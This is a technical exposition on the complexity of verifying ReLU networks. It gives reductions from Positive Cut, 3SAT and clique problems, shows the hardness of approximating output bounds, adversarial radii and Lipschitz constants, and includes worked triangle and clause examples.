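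| Vertex on its own | Edges in the cut | Weight if edge 12 has weight 1 | Weight if edge 12 has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 13 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 and 23 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 and 23 | −4 | −4 |

If edge 12 has weight 1, no cut is positive. Raising the weight to 3 makes two cuts positive. A triangle is quick to check, but a graph with n vertices has $2^{n-1} - 1$ cuts, and Positive Cut is NP-complete. The proof is in the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues. A short version appeared at the conference COLT as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025).

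They start from Densest Cut, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. The density of a cut is the number of edges between the two groups divided by the number of pairs of vertices between them, and the question is whether any cut has a density above a given fraction a/b. To turn this into Positive Cut, join every pair of vertices by an edge, with weight b − a if the original graph has an edge there and −a if it doesn't. If a cut separates P pairs, and E of them are edges of the original graph, its weight is

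$$(b-a)E - a(P-E) = bE - aP,$$

which is positive exactly when E/P is above a/b.

### From the graph to a network

The network has one input for each vertex and computes

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j| = \sum_{ij} w_{ij}\big(\max(0,\, x_i - x_j) + \max(0,\, x_j - x_i)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the edges and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of edge ij. This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two units per edge and no biases.

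If the inputs are 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for the rest, $|x_i - x_j|$ is 1 for edges in the cut and 0 for all others. The output is then the weight of the cut, so a cut with positive weight gives a positive output.

The converse has to deal with fractional inputs, which broke the first network built from set cover. Here they do no harm. Take any input with coordinates between 0 and 1, let a threshold t rise from 0 to 1, and let $S_t$ be the group of vertices with $x_i > t$. Edge ij lies in the cut between $S_t$ and the other vertices while t is between $x_i$ and $x_j$, which is a stretch of length $|x_i - x_j|$. Adding this up over all edges gives

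$$\varphi(x) = \int_0^1 w(S_t)\, dt,$$

where $w(S_t)$ is the weight of that cut, or 0 if one of the groups is empty. The output is an average of cut weights, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

For example, give the triangle the weights 3, −2 and −2 and the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.2). Computing φ directly gives 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.8. For t between 0.2 and 0.5, one group is {1, 2} and the cut has weight −4. For t between 0.5 and 0.9, one group is {1} and the cut has weight 1. For any other t, one group is empty, so the cut has weight 0. The average weight is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8, which equals φ. Changing the input to (1, 0, 0) selects the better cut and raises φ to 1.

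The largest output over the box $[0,1]^n$ is therefore the weight of the heaviest cut, or 0 if no cut has positive weight. Froese and colleagues prove the same result using cones. Inputs whose coordinates come in the same order form a cone on which the network is linear. The edges of this cone correspond to cuts, so if φ is positive anywhere in the cone, it is positive on one of those edges.

Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is hard on every input set that contains a ball, however small, and for every threshold. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around the origin, for example, the largest output is 2r times the weight of the heaviest cut, because adding the same number to all the inputs leaves φ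 unchanged. Suitable biases can move the origin to any other point and the threshold from 0 to any other value.

The problem also has a geometric form. A zonotope is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each of several line segments. The units with positive output weights define one zonotope, those with negative output weights define another, and the network's output is positive for some input exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second. In the triangle, edge 12 with weight w gives the segment from $-w(e_1 - e_2)$ to $w(e_1 - e_2)$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The two negative edges give a parallelogram that reaches $2(e_1 - e_2)$ and no farther in that direction, so the segment fits inside when w is 1 and sticks out when w is 3. Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved in 2021 that deciding whether one zonotope contains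 another is coNP-hard, which gives a second proof that this verification problem is hard.

### Why every factor fails

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returns an upper bound U that is at most α times the true maximum. If the graph has no positive cut, the maximum is 0, so U must be 0. If it has one, the maximum is at least 1 because the weights are whole numbers, so U is also at least 1. Checking whether U is zero therefore solves Positive Cut. This argument holds for any α, even one as large as $2^n$.

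If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time method for bounding outputs therefore gives a positive upper bound for some network whose output never rises above 0. One such method bounds each hidden unit separately. In the network for the first triangle, each of the two units for edge 12 can reach 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 0.

In their 2026 zonotope paper, Froese and colleagues restate the theorem: it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum output over a polyhedron, a region defined by linear inequalities, within any multiplicative factor. They also ask whether the problem gets easier with few inputs, since the Positive Cut network needs one input for every vertex. For a network with one hidden layer, n units and d inputs, enumerating the linear pieces takes time about $n^d$ times a polynomial. With 1,000 units, $n^d$ is a billion for three inputs and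 $10^{30}$ for ten.

A better algorithm would take time f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. To show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, Froese and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains a clique with one vertex of each colour. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them.

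The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Every vertex receives a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. For example, five vertices could receive 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. For each colour, one term of the output has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, another term has a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of an edge's two endpoints. The output therefore has T = k + k(k − 1)/2 terms, each between 0 and 1. If the inputs are the numbers of a clique, all the terms are 1. If there is no clique, every input makes at least one term 0, so the output is at most T − 1. The last bias subtracts T − 1, which makes the largest output 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise. An approximation within any factor would therefore again be enough to decide whether there is a clique.

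This rules out the better algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption in parameterized complexity that is weaker than ETH.

### The objection about zero

These results might not worry someone who uses bounds in practice, because an approximation ratio depends on where zero lies. Adding 1,000 to the last bias of the triangle networks changes their largest outputs from 0 and 1 to 1,000 and 1,001, and an approximation within one per cent is too coarse to distinguish them.

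The Positive Cut theorem is weak when error is measured relative to the range of the output. The triangle's output runs from −4 to 0 in one case and from −4 to 1 in the other, which is a noticeable difference. In a graph with thousands of edges, the output may run down to minus several thousand, while the largest output is still either 0 or perhaps only 1. A bound that is off by a thousandth of the range would not show whether a positive cut exists, so the reduction gives no reason to think such a bound is hard to compute.

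Answering the objection requires a network in which the two cases differ by a fixed fraction of the range. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, constructs one from logical formulas, because a gap of that size also remains when noise is added to the weights.

### Four ReLUs per clause

Let a formula have m clauses, each with three literals on different variables. As in the reduction by Katz and colleagues, each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and a literal has the value $\ell = x_i$ or $\ell = 1 - x_i$. A clause with literal values $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$ adds the following to the output:

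$$\tfrac23 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\big(0,\; \ell_j - \tfrac12\big) \;-\; \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3}{3} - \tfrac13\Big).$$

The first three units count the true literals, and the fourth, the overflow unit, subtracts the excess when there is more than one:

| True literals | First three units | Overflow unit | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
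| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When all the inputs are 0 or 1, the output is a third of the number of true clauses. Let u be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false. The best such input then gives (m − u)/3, and Soltanalian proves that no fractional input does better:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \frac{m-u}{3}.$$

With the clause units of Katz and colleagues, setting every variable to 1/2 made every formula look satisfiable. Here, the same input turns off the first three units of each clause, while the overflow unit subtracts 1/6. The output for m clauses is therefore −m/6, the lowest value the network can take.

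The proof rounds every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going up to 1, and shows that this never lowers the output. For a literal with value ℓ, let δ be the smaller of ℓ and 1 − ℓ, the distance to the nearest whole number. Then

$$\tfrac23 \max\big(0,\; \ell - \tfrac12\big) = \frac{\ell - \delta}{3}.$$

If ℓ is below 1/2, then δ = ℓ and both sides are 0. Otherwise δ = 1 − ℓ, and both sides are (2ℓ − 1)/3. Write s for the sum of the three literal values in a clause and D for the sum of their distances. The first three units contribute (s − D)/3, the overflow unit takes away whatever part of s/3 exceeds 1/3, and the clause total comes to

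$$\frac{\min(s,\, 1) - D}{3}.$$

Rounding doesn't lower the contribution of any clause. If the rounded assignment makes a clause true, the clause contributes 1/3 after rounding and contributed at most (1 − D)/3 before. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, all three literals were rounded down, so each value equals its own distance and s = D. The clause then contributed (min(D, 1) − D)/3 before rounding, which is 0 or negative, and contributes 0 afterwards. So the maximum is at an input of zeros and ones.

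For instance, literal values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 give s = 1.3 and D = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the clause contributes (1 − 1.1)/3, or about −0.03. Rounding the values to 1, 0 and 0 raises the contribution to 1/3.

Soltanalian also compared the formula (m − u)/3 with the maxima that an exact solver found for 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. The two differed by at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

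### The gap from Håstad's theorem

How far apart the two cases are depends on how hard it is to approximate u. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas where every assignment satisfies at most a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, for any fixed ε > 0. In the first case u is 0 and the largest output is m/3. In the second case u is at least (1/8 − ε)m, so the largest output is at most

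$$\frac{m}{3}\Big(\frac78 + \varepsilon\Big) \approx \frac{7m}{24}.$$

Soltanalian sets ε = 1/40, so 7/8 + ε = 9/10. With 600 clauses, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180. A verifier that could decide whether it exceeds 190 would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

We can also express the gap as a fraction of the output's range. The output runs from −m/6 to (m − u)/3, a range of m/2 − u/3. Suppose a fast algorithm gave an upper bound that exceeds the maximum by less than a fraction β of this range. For a satisfiable formula, the bound would be at least m/3. For u = m/8, the maximum is 7m/24 and the range is 11m/24, so with β = 1/11 the bound would be below 7m/24 + m/24 = m/3. A larger u lowers this limit, and the ε in Håstad's theorem can be made arbitrarily small. So if P ≠ NP, then for any fixed fraction smaller than 1/11, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error below that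 fraction of the range.

A formula with eight clauses has exactly these proportions. It has three variables, and its clauses cover all eight ways of choosing which variables to negate. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so u = 1. The corresponding network has 32 hidden units and outputs from −4/3 to 7/3. Replacing the clause that is false when all the variables are false with a copy of another clause makes the formula satisfiable and raises the maximum output to 8/3. An upper bound of 8/3 is therefore exact for the second network but too high by 1/3 for the first, which is 1/11 of the first network's output range.

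These networks can't give a stronger result. A random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false with probability 1/8, so some assignment makes at most m/8 of the m clauses false. The constant m/3 is therefore always a valid upper bound within 1/11 of the range, and it requires no computation.

A second hidden layer removes this limit. Take the Positive Cut network φ, add an input y between 0 and 1, and let the output be

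$$\psi(x, y) = \max(0,\, \varphi(x)) - \max(0,\, \varphi(x) - 1) - c\,y$$

for a constant c > 0. The first two terms cut φ off below 0 and above 1, so ψ runs from −c to 0 if the graph has no positive cut and from −c to 1 if it has one. An upper bound that exceeds the maximum by at most β times the range is at most βc in the first case and at least 1 in the second. Choosing c = 1/(2β) makes these 1/2 and 1, whatever β is. With two hidden layers, then, it is NP-hard to guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the range, and it no longer matters where the zero lies.

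### Networks with a single input

The reductions so far use a number of inputs that grows with the problem. With a single input and one hidden layer, the maximum over an interval is easy to find, because the graph has at most one kink per unit and it is enough to evaluate the function at the kinks and the two ends. More layers can multiply the number of linear pieces. For k hidden layers of n units each and d inputs, the enumeration algorithm in the 2026 zonotope paper by Froese and colleagues takes time $n^{kd}$ times a polynomial. With one input, the problem can therefore be hard only if the depth grows.

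Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verifying a network of growing depth is NP-complete, even if it has only one input, between 0 and 1, and four units per hidden layer. They encode a truth assignment in that input as a base-4 number. The i-th digit after the point is 1 if the i-th variable is true and 3 if it is false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

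Valid inputs use only the base-4 digits 1 and 3, so they lie either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1. The network computes the first digit with a function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises linearly to 3 at 3/4, and stays at 3 from there on. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting the first digit brings the next digit to the front. Binary digits wouldn't work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, while a ReLU network is continuous.

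For each clause, the network reads all the digits in turn and moves each one to the end, so 7/16 (0.13 in base 4) becomes 13/16 (0.31) and then 7/16 again. A second number records the results, with a base-4 digit of 3 for each false clause and 0 for each true one, and the last layers count the 3s. The output at a valid input is therefore the number of false clauses. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of 0 over the valid inputs from a minimum of at least (1/8 − ε)m. Three units per layer are enough for the construction so far.

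An input that is not a valid encoding could still produce a small output, and no continuous function can turn every number between 0 and 1 into a valid encoding without always producing the same one. Bournez and colleagues penalise invalid inputs instead. The penalty comes from the function

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \text{if } \tfrac14 \le x < \tfrac12, \\ 4x - 3 & \text{if } \tfrac34 \le x \le 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

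If a number's first digit is 1 or 3, F removes that digit. F maps every other number to 1, and maps 1 to itself. For n variables, applying F n times gives 0 at exactly the $2^n$ valid encodings, which for two variables are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramps create extra zeros, but only very close to shorter encodings, such as 1/4 when there are two variables. More layers fill in the missing digits at these zeros, and the count of false clauses then differs by at most 1/16 from the count for a genuine assignment.

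The fourth unit in each layer carries the penalty p to the end, where the network multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the count. The weight must grow with m, for example as m/4, to keep the gap large. With this weight, the output is at least m/8 if p is at least 1/2. If p is smaller, the count is close to that of some assignment. The minimum over the whole interval is therefore 0 for a satisfiable formula and at least (1/8 − ε)m − 1/16 for the other kind of formula, where ε is Håstad's. The output stays between 0 and 5m/4, so the gap is about a tenth of the range, and adding a constant to the output doesn't change that fraction. Reversing the sign of the last layer gives the same result for the maximum.

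A narrow network has to evaluate the clauses one after another and read every digit again for each clause, so its depth is proportional to the number of clauses times the number of variables. A wide network can evaluate all the clauses in parallel. The problem is easy with only one unit per layer, because the output is then monotonic. For two or three units per layer, the complexity on the whole interval is open.

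Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the role of depth further by applying the same block of width 4 repeatedly. They ask whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region within T steps. The problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a row of T strokes. If T is written in binary, a short input can specify exponentially many steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a bound on T, the problem is undecidable. The block can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the question becomes whether a program ever halts.

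Bournez and colleagues take this to show that the computation needed for certification grows with depth, or with the number of steps, and not with width. This is true of narrow networks, but a Positive Cut network has only one hidden layer and is hard because it has many inputs and units. Enumeration takes polynomial time only if the number of inputs and the depth both stay below fixed limits.

The narrow networks also need extremely precise weights. In the construction of Bournez and colleagues, the width of the ramps for m clauses and n variables is

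$$\varepsilon = 4^{-(m^2 + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)}.$$

For ten clauses and five variables this is $4^{-222}$, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴. Writing it down takes 444 binary digits, which is acceptable in a proof about polynomial time. But double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits and rounds 1/4 − ε to 1/4, so nobody could run this network as written on standard hardware. The clause network of Soltanalian avoids this problem because all its weights and biases are simple fractions between −1 and 1, and no hidden unit takes more than three inputs.

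## The radius in other norms and beyond the logarithmic factor

The factor of ln n from set cover applies to the ℓ1 radius, but verifiers often use other norms. Reluplex measures changes in ℓ∞, and Weng and colleagues test their fast method in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that computing the radius exactly was known to be NP-complete in ℓ∞ and that approximating it was known to be hard in ℓ1. It lists no hardness of approximation for ℓ∞. But a short argument from the Positive Cut theorem shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within even an exponentially large factor in any of these norms.

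### Set cover in the ℓp norm

The ℓp norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' p-th powers, taken in absolute value. In the threshold network built from set cover, every adversarial change has at least k coordinates above 1 − 1/d, where k is the size of the smallest cover, and k coordinates barely above that level are enough. Therefore

$$r_0 = \left(1 - \frac1d\right) k^{1/p}.$$

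In the earlier example with three sets and k = 2, the radius is 1.33 in ℓ1, 0.94 in ℓ2 and 0.67 in ℓ∞.

A gap of α between cover sizes becomes a gap of $\alpha^{1/p}$ between $\ell_p$ radii, so the hardness factor shrinks to about $(\ln n)^{1/p}$. For a trillion elements, the factor is 27.6 in ℓ1, 5.3 in ℓ2 and 1.4 in ℓ10. In ℓ∞ it is 1, so this argument doesn't rule out any approximation factor.

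A different network avoids this loss. Give the threshold network F one more input s, and let the new output be

$$\min\Big(F(u),\; s - \sum_j \max(0, u_j)\Big).$$

The decision now flips only if the chosen sets form a cover and s exceeds the sum of the positive inputs. That sum is more than (1 − 1/d)k for every cover, so s must also exceed (1 − 1/d)k, and the ℓ∞ radius is (1 − 1/d)k. This restores the factor of ln n in ℓ∞, but one can prove much larger factors than a logarithm.

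### An exponential factor from Positive Cut

Froese and colleagues state the Positive Cut theorem for outputs. The version for the radius does not seem to have been published, but its derivation is short. The Positive Cut network computes $\varphi(x) = \sum w_{ij}|x_i - x_j|$ for a graph with integer edge weights. If the heaviest cut has a positive weight w, the largest value of φ in the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around the origin is 2rw. If no cut has positive weight, φ is never positive.

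Choose a large number R and a small η > 0, with η below R, and let

$$f(x) = \varphi(x) - \eta + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\max(0,\, x_j - R) + \max(0,\, -x_j - R)\big].$$

The decision is "yes" where f(x) > 0. At the starting input $x_0 = 0$, the output is −η, so the decision is "no". The sum is zero when every input lies between −R and R, and it grows outside that box. The network has one hidden layer, with two units for each edge and two for each vertex.

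Suppose first that the graph has a positive cut. Inside the box, the largest value of f at distance r is 2rw − η, which becomes positive once r passes η/(2w). Since the weights are integers, w is at least 1, and

$$r_0 = \frac{\eta}{2w} \le \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

Now suppose that it has none. Then f is at most −η in the whole ball of radius R. In a larger ball of radius c, each input adds at most c − R to the output, so f is at most n(c − R) − η. Setting every input to c attains this value, because φ is zero when all inputs are equal. Hence

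$$r_0 = R + \frac{\eta}{n}.$$

An algorithm that approximates the radius within a factor of 2R/η would tell the two cases apart and so solve Positive Cut.

Writing down $\eta = 2^{-q}$ takes about q binary digits, so with R = 1 the reduction still runs in polynomial time if q is any polynomial in the number m of hidden units. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ∞ radius within a factor of $2^{p(m)}$ for any polynomial p, even for networks with one hidden layer.

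The same holds in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The ℓp norm of a change is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most n times its ℓ∞ norm, so the radius is at most nη/2 in the first case and at least R in the second. Replacing η with η/n brings the first bound back to η/2.

The triangle graph gives a network with 12 hidden units. Edges 13 and 23 have weight −2, and edge 12 has weight 1 or 3. With R = 1 and η = 0.001:

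| Weight of edge 12 | Heaviest cut | Output at the origin | Output at (0.0006, −0.0006, −0.0006) | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none positive | −0.001 | −0.0022 | 1.0003 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

Changing one weight from 1 to 3 divides the radius by about 2,000, regardless of the size of the graph. Ruling out a factor of 100 through set cover takes about 10⁴³ elements, whereas here η = 0.02 is enough for any graph.

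Without the sum added to φ, the radius would be infinite whenever there is no positive cut, and the theorem would only separate finite radii from infinite ones. With η = 0, the radius would be 0 whenever there is a positive cut, which would rule out approximation within any finite factor. Weng and colleagues' definition allows a radius of 0, since it only requires the output at the starting input to be at most 0, but the starting input would then lie exactly on the decision boundary, which is a degenerate case.

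The theorem cannot be made much stronger. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the radius is the optimal value of a linear program whose coefficients have polynomially many digits, so a radius that is neither zero nor infinite lies between $2^{-N}$ and $2^{N}$ for some N polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the network. For such a radius, a program that always returns $2^{-N}$ is sound and has an exponential approximation factor, though the bound it certifies is too small to be useful.

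### Networks with few inputs

The Positive Cut network has one input per vertex. The clique network in the 2026 zonotope paper by Froese and colleagues has only one input per colour, but its biases prevent us from shrinking an adversarial example towards the origin. They remove the biases by adding an input y. Each bias b in the hidden layer becomes b·y, and the last bias becomes b·|y|, which takes two more units in the same layer. Multiplying all inputs by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number.

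For y = 1 the new network computes the same function as the old one. For y = −1 it computes the mirror image, because the three units that form each spike have weights that leave the spike unchanged when every input changes sign. For y = 0 the spikes cancel and the output is 0. The output is therefore positive for some input exactly when the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour.

This network can replace φ in the derivation above. If there is a clique, the network outputs 1 at an input whose largest coordinate M is at most about the cube of the number of vertices. Shrinking that input shows that the radius is at most ηM, whereas the radius is at least R if there is no clique. So unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network can achieve any of the exponential factors, even if that time may grow arbitrarily fast with the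 number of inputs.

In deep networks, one input is enough. The narrow network of Bournez and colleagues has an output N between 0 and 5m/4 for a formula with m clauses. Over inputs from 0 to 1, its minimum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable, and it is NP-hard to tell this case from a minimum of at least m/10. Let c(x) be x/η, cut off below 0 and above 1, and take

$$f(x) = \frac{m}{20} - N(c(x)) + \max(0,\, x - R).$$

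At x = 0 the penalty for invalid encodings keeps N high, so the decision there is "no". A satisfying assignment produces an adversarial example between 0 and η. In the other case, f stays at or below −m/20 up to R. The radius is again at most η in the first case and at least R in the second, but this time the output is also well away from zero on both sides.

### Requiring a margin

That last property matters because the change in a Positive Cut network's output may be too small to have practical importance. Near the origin, for example, the triangle network's output rises from −0.001 to just above 0. The output of any ReLU network is zero at the point where the decision flips, because the network is continuous, so it is more useful to ask how much farther the input must move for the output to change clearly.

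Suppose an adversarial example counts only if the output exceeds a margin γ. The radius is then the ordinary radius of the same network with its last bias lowered by γ, so the formulas above still apply, with η + γ in place of η. For the triangle:

| Margin γ | Radius with a positive cut | Radius without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 1.0003 | 2,001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 1.0037 | 182 |
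| 0.1 | 0.0505 | 1.0337 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5005 | 1.3337 | 2.7 |

The margin removes most of the gap here, but only because the edge weights stayed the same. If they are all multiplied by 1,000, a margin of 1 restricts the networks about as little as a margin of 0.001 did before. A margin is therefore a real restriction only when it is set relative to the output's range, and by that measure the Positive Cut networks with one hidden layer do poorly, as they did for output bounds.

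A second hidden layer again solves this. Let u(x) = f(x) + η, with f as in the Positive Cut construction, and take

$$\hat f(x) = -1 + \frac{2}{\eta}\big[\max(0,\, u(x)) - \max(0,\, u(x) - \eta)\big].$$

The output always lies between −1 and 1, and it is −1 at the origin. If there is a positive cut, the output reaches 1 at a distance of η/(2w) from the origin. If there is none, the output stays at −1 throughout the ball of radius R. Approximating the radius within a factor of 2R/η is still NP-hard even if an adversarial example has to move the output from −1 to 1. For the triangle with edge weight 3, the input (0.0005, −0.0005, −0.0005) moves the output to 1.

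This requires a very steep network. The triangle's output rises by 2 over a distance of 0.0005, a slope of 4,000. If the output can rise by at most L per unit of change in the input, then no example with margin γ is closer to the input than γ/L. Among networks whose radius is at most R, the ratio between the largest and smallest possible radius is then at most RL/γ. A margin therefore limits the hardness factor only if steepness is also limited.

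With one hidden layer, a small constant factor survives every margin. Soltanalian points out that giving every edge of a graph weight 1 makes the network's maximum over the unit box equal to the size of the graph's largest cut, which Håstad proved hard to approximate within any factor below 17/16. Write C for that size and subtract θ > 0 from the output. With a margin of γ, the ℓ∞ radius around the origin is

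$$\frac{\theta + \gamma}{2C}.$$

The margin multiplies the radius by the same amount for every graph, so ratios between radii don't change. Approximating the radius within any factor below 17/16, an error of about 6 per cent, is therefore NP-hard for every γ. These constructions leave open whether a much larger factor is possible with one hidden layer and a margin proportional to the range.

Hardness with a margin also holds for some smooth activation functions, so it does not depend on the sharp corners of the ReLU. Bournez and colleagues show this for networks that apply a narrow block repeatedly. If the block has width 6 and the activation function meets certain conditions, approximating the worst-case output within some fixed additive error is NP-hard.

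### Noise in the weights

Another version of the objection is that hard networks depend on exact weights, which no trained network would have. This is true of the exponential factors. Adding noise much larger than η to the last bias of the Positive Cut radius network makes the output at the origin positive about half the time, so the original decision may change.

However, noise does not make exact verification easy in general. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias of the network built from 3SAT, then clips and rounds the results. Before the noise is added, the maximum is at least $m/60$ above or below the threshold, where $m$ is the number of clauses. The noise's total effect also grows in proportion to $m$, but with a smaller constant, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least $1 -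 e^{-m/8}$.

If a complete verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise for every original network, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm that rarely errs. Complexity theorists write this conclusion as NP ⊆ BPP and generally believe it is false.

Soltanalian also examined why the margin has to grow with the network, using test networks that combined up to 128 copies of an eight-clause block. Soltanalian measured the noise level at which the proof's error bound still guaranteed the answer half the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when every block contained a clause that had to be false. When only one block did, it fell from 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128. Positive Cut resembles the second case, since the heaviest cut may have weight 1 in a graph of any size.

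The theorem starts from worst-case networks and adds noise to them, so it does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained ones. A large margin does not guarantee that existing verifiers will succeed, either. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks from pairs of units that can each be off, but never both at once. With one input x, such a pair is max(0, 1 + x) and max(0, 1 − x). The larger of the two is 1 + |x|, which is never below 1. On the interval from −2 to 2, however, each unit can be 0, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound of at most 0. It certifies no radius above 1, although the decision never flips. A verifier that bounds the two units together would certify the network immediately, so such instances show weaknesses in particular verifiers without showing that the problem is hard for all of them.

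## Lipschitz constants as a route to the radius

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change. Together with the output at the starting input, it gives a certified radius. Once the constant is known, certifying each further input takes one evaluation of the network and one division. The certified radius can be smaller than the true radius even when the constant is exact, and a fast algorithm may overestimate the constant, which shrinks the certified radius further by the same factor.

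### The certificate and its looseness

For a chosen norm, the Lipschitz constant L of f is the smallest number such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Suppose the decision is "yes" where f is positive, and $f(x_0) > 0$. At any input x where the decision is "no", f(x) is at most 0, so

$$f(x_0) \le f(x_0) - f(x) \le L\,\|x - x_0\|, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_0 \ge \frac{f(x_0)}{L}.$$

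The numerator is the margin, the distance between the output and the value at which the decision flips.

The first example network, $f(x) = 3 - \max(0, 2x - 2) - \max(0, -x)$, has slopes 1, 0 and −2, so L = 2. The margin at 0 is 3, which gives a certified radius of 1.5, while the true radius is 2.5. The certified radius is smaller because it is calculated as if the output fell at the steepest slope all the way from 0, but this network is flat between 0 and 1.

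A local Lipschitz constant can help. If $L_R$ is the Lipschitz constant within the ball of radius R around $x_0$, the smaller of R and $f(x_0)/L_R$ is a certified radius. The table adds the two earlier networks g and h, which start at 0 and change their decision when the output reaches 1. The network g is flat up to 1 and then rises with slope 100. The network h rises with slope 50 for the first 0.01 and slowly after that.

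| Network | True radius | Certified with the global constant | Best certified with a local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| g | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| h | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The local certificate is almost exact for g, because the ball of radius 1 excludes the steep part. It does not help for h, whose steep part is right next to the starting input. Making that part steeper would again make the approximation ratio arbitrarily large, even though every constant in the table is exact.

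This looseness comes from the function, not the decision boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for every Lipschitz function, there is a Lipschitz function with the same boundary for which the certificate is tight. In the first example, min(x + 3, 2.5 − x) is such a function. It changes sign at −3 and 2.5, as f does, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its value at 0 is 2.5, so it certifies exactly the true radius. The theorem is useful for choosing what to train, but writing down the better function for an existing network requires knowing where the boundary is.

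### The constant as a largest gradient

A ReLU network is affine on each of its pieces, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm on any piece, measured in the dual of the input norm. If input changes are measured in ℓ∞, every input can change by the full amount at once, so the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up. In ℓ1, the output changes most when the whole change is made to one input, so only the gradient entry with the largest absolute value counts. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. A piece with gradient (3, −4) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 7 in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1.

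Only gradients inside the linear pieces count toward the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) point out in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that automatic differentiation can give wrong gradients on the borders between pieces. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, but the software library PyTorch sets the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Almost all choices of weights avoid this problem.

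### Exact computation is hard with one hidden layer

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. They reduced from the problem of minimising a concave quadratic function over the corners of a hypercube. Finding the largest cut of a graph is a special case of that problem, and reducing from it gives a simple network.

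Each edge of the graph gets an arbitrary direction. The network has one input per edge and one hidden unit per vertex. Each unit adds the inputs of the edges that leave its vertex and subtracts those of the edges that enter it, and the output is the sum of all the units. Suppose the units that are on belong to a set S of vertices. The gradient entry for an edge with both ends in S is 0, because the contributions +1 and −1 cancel. The entry is also 0 for an edge with no end in S. It is +1 or −1 for an edge in the cut, which has exactly one end in S. The gradient therefore has one nonzero entry for each edge in the cut.

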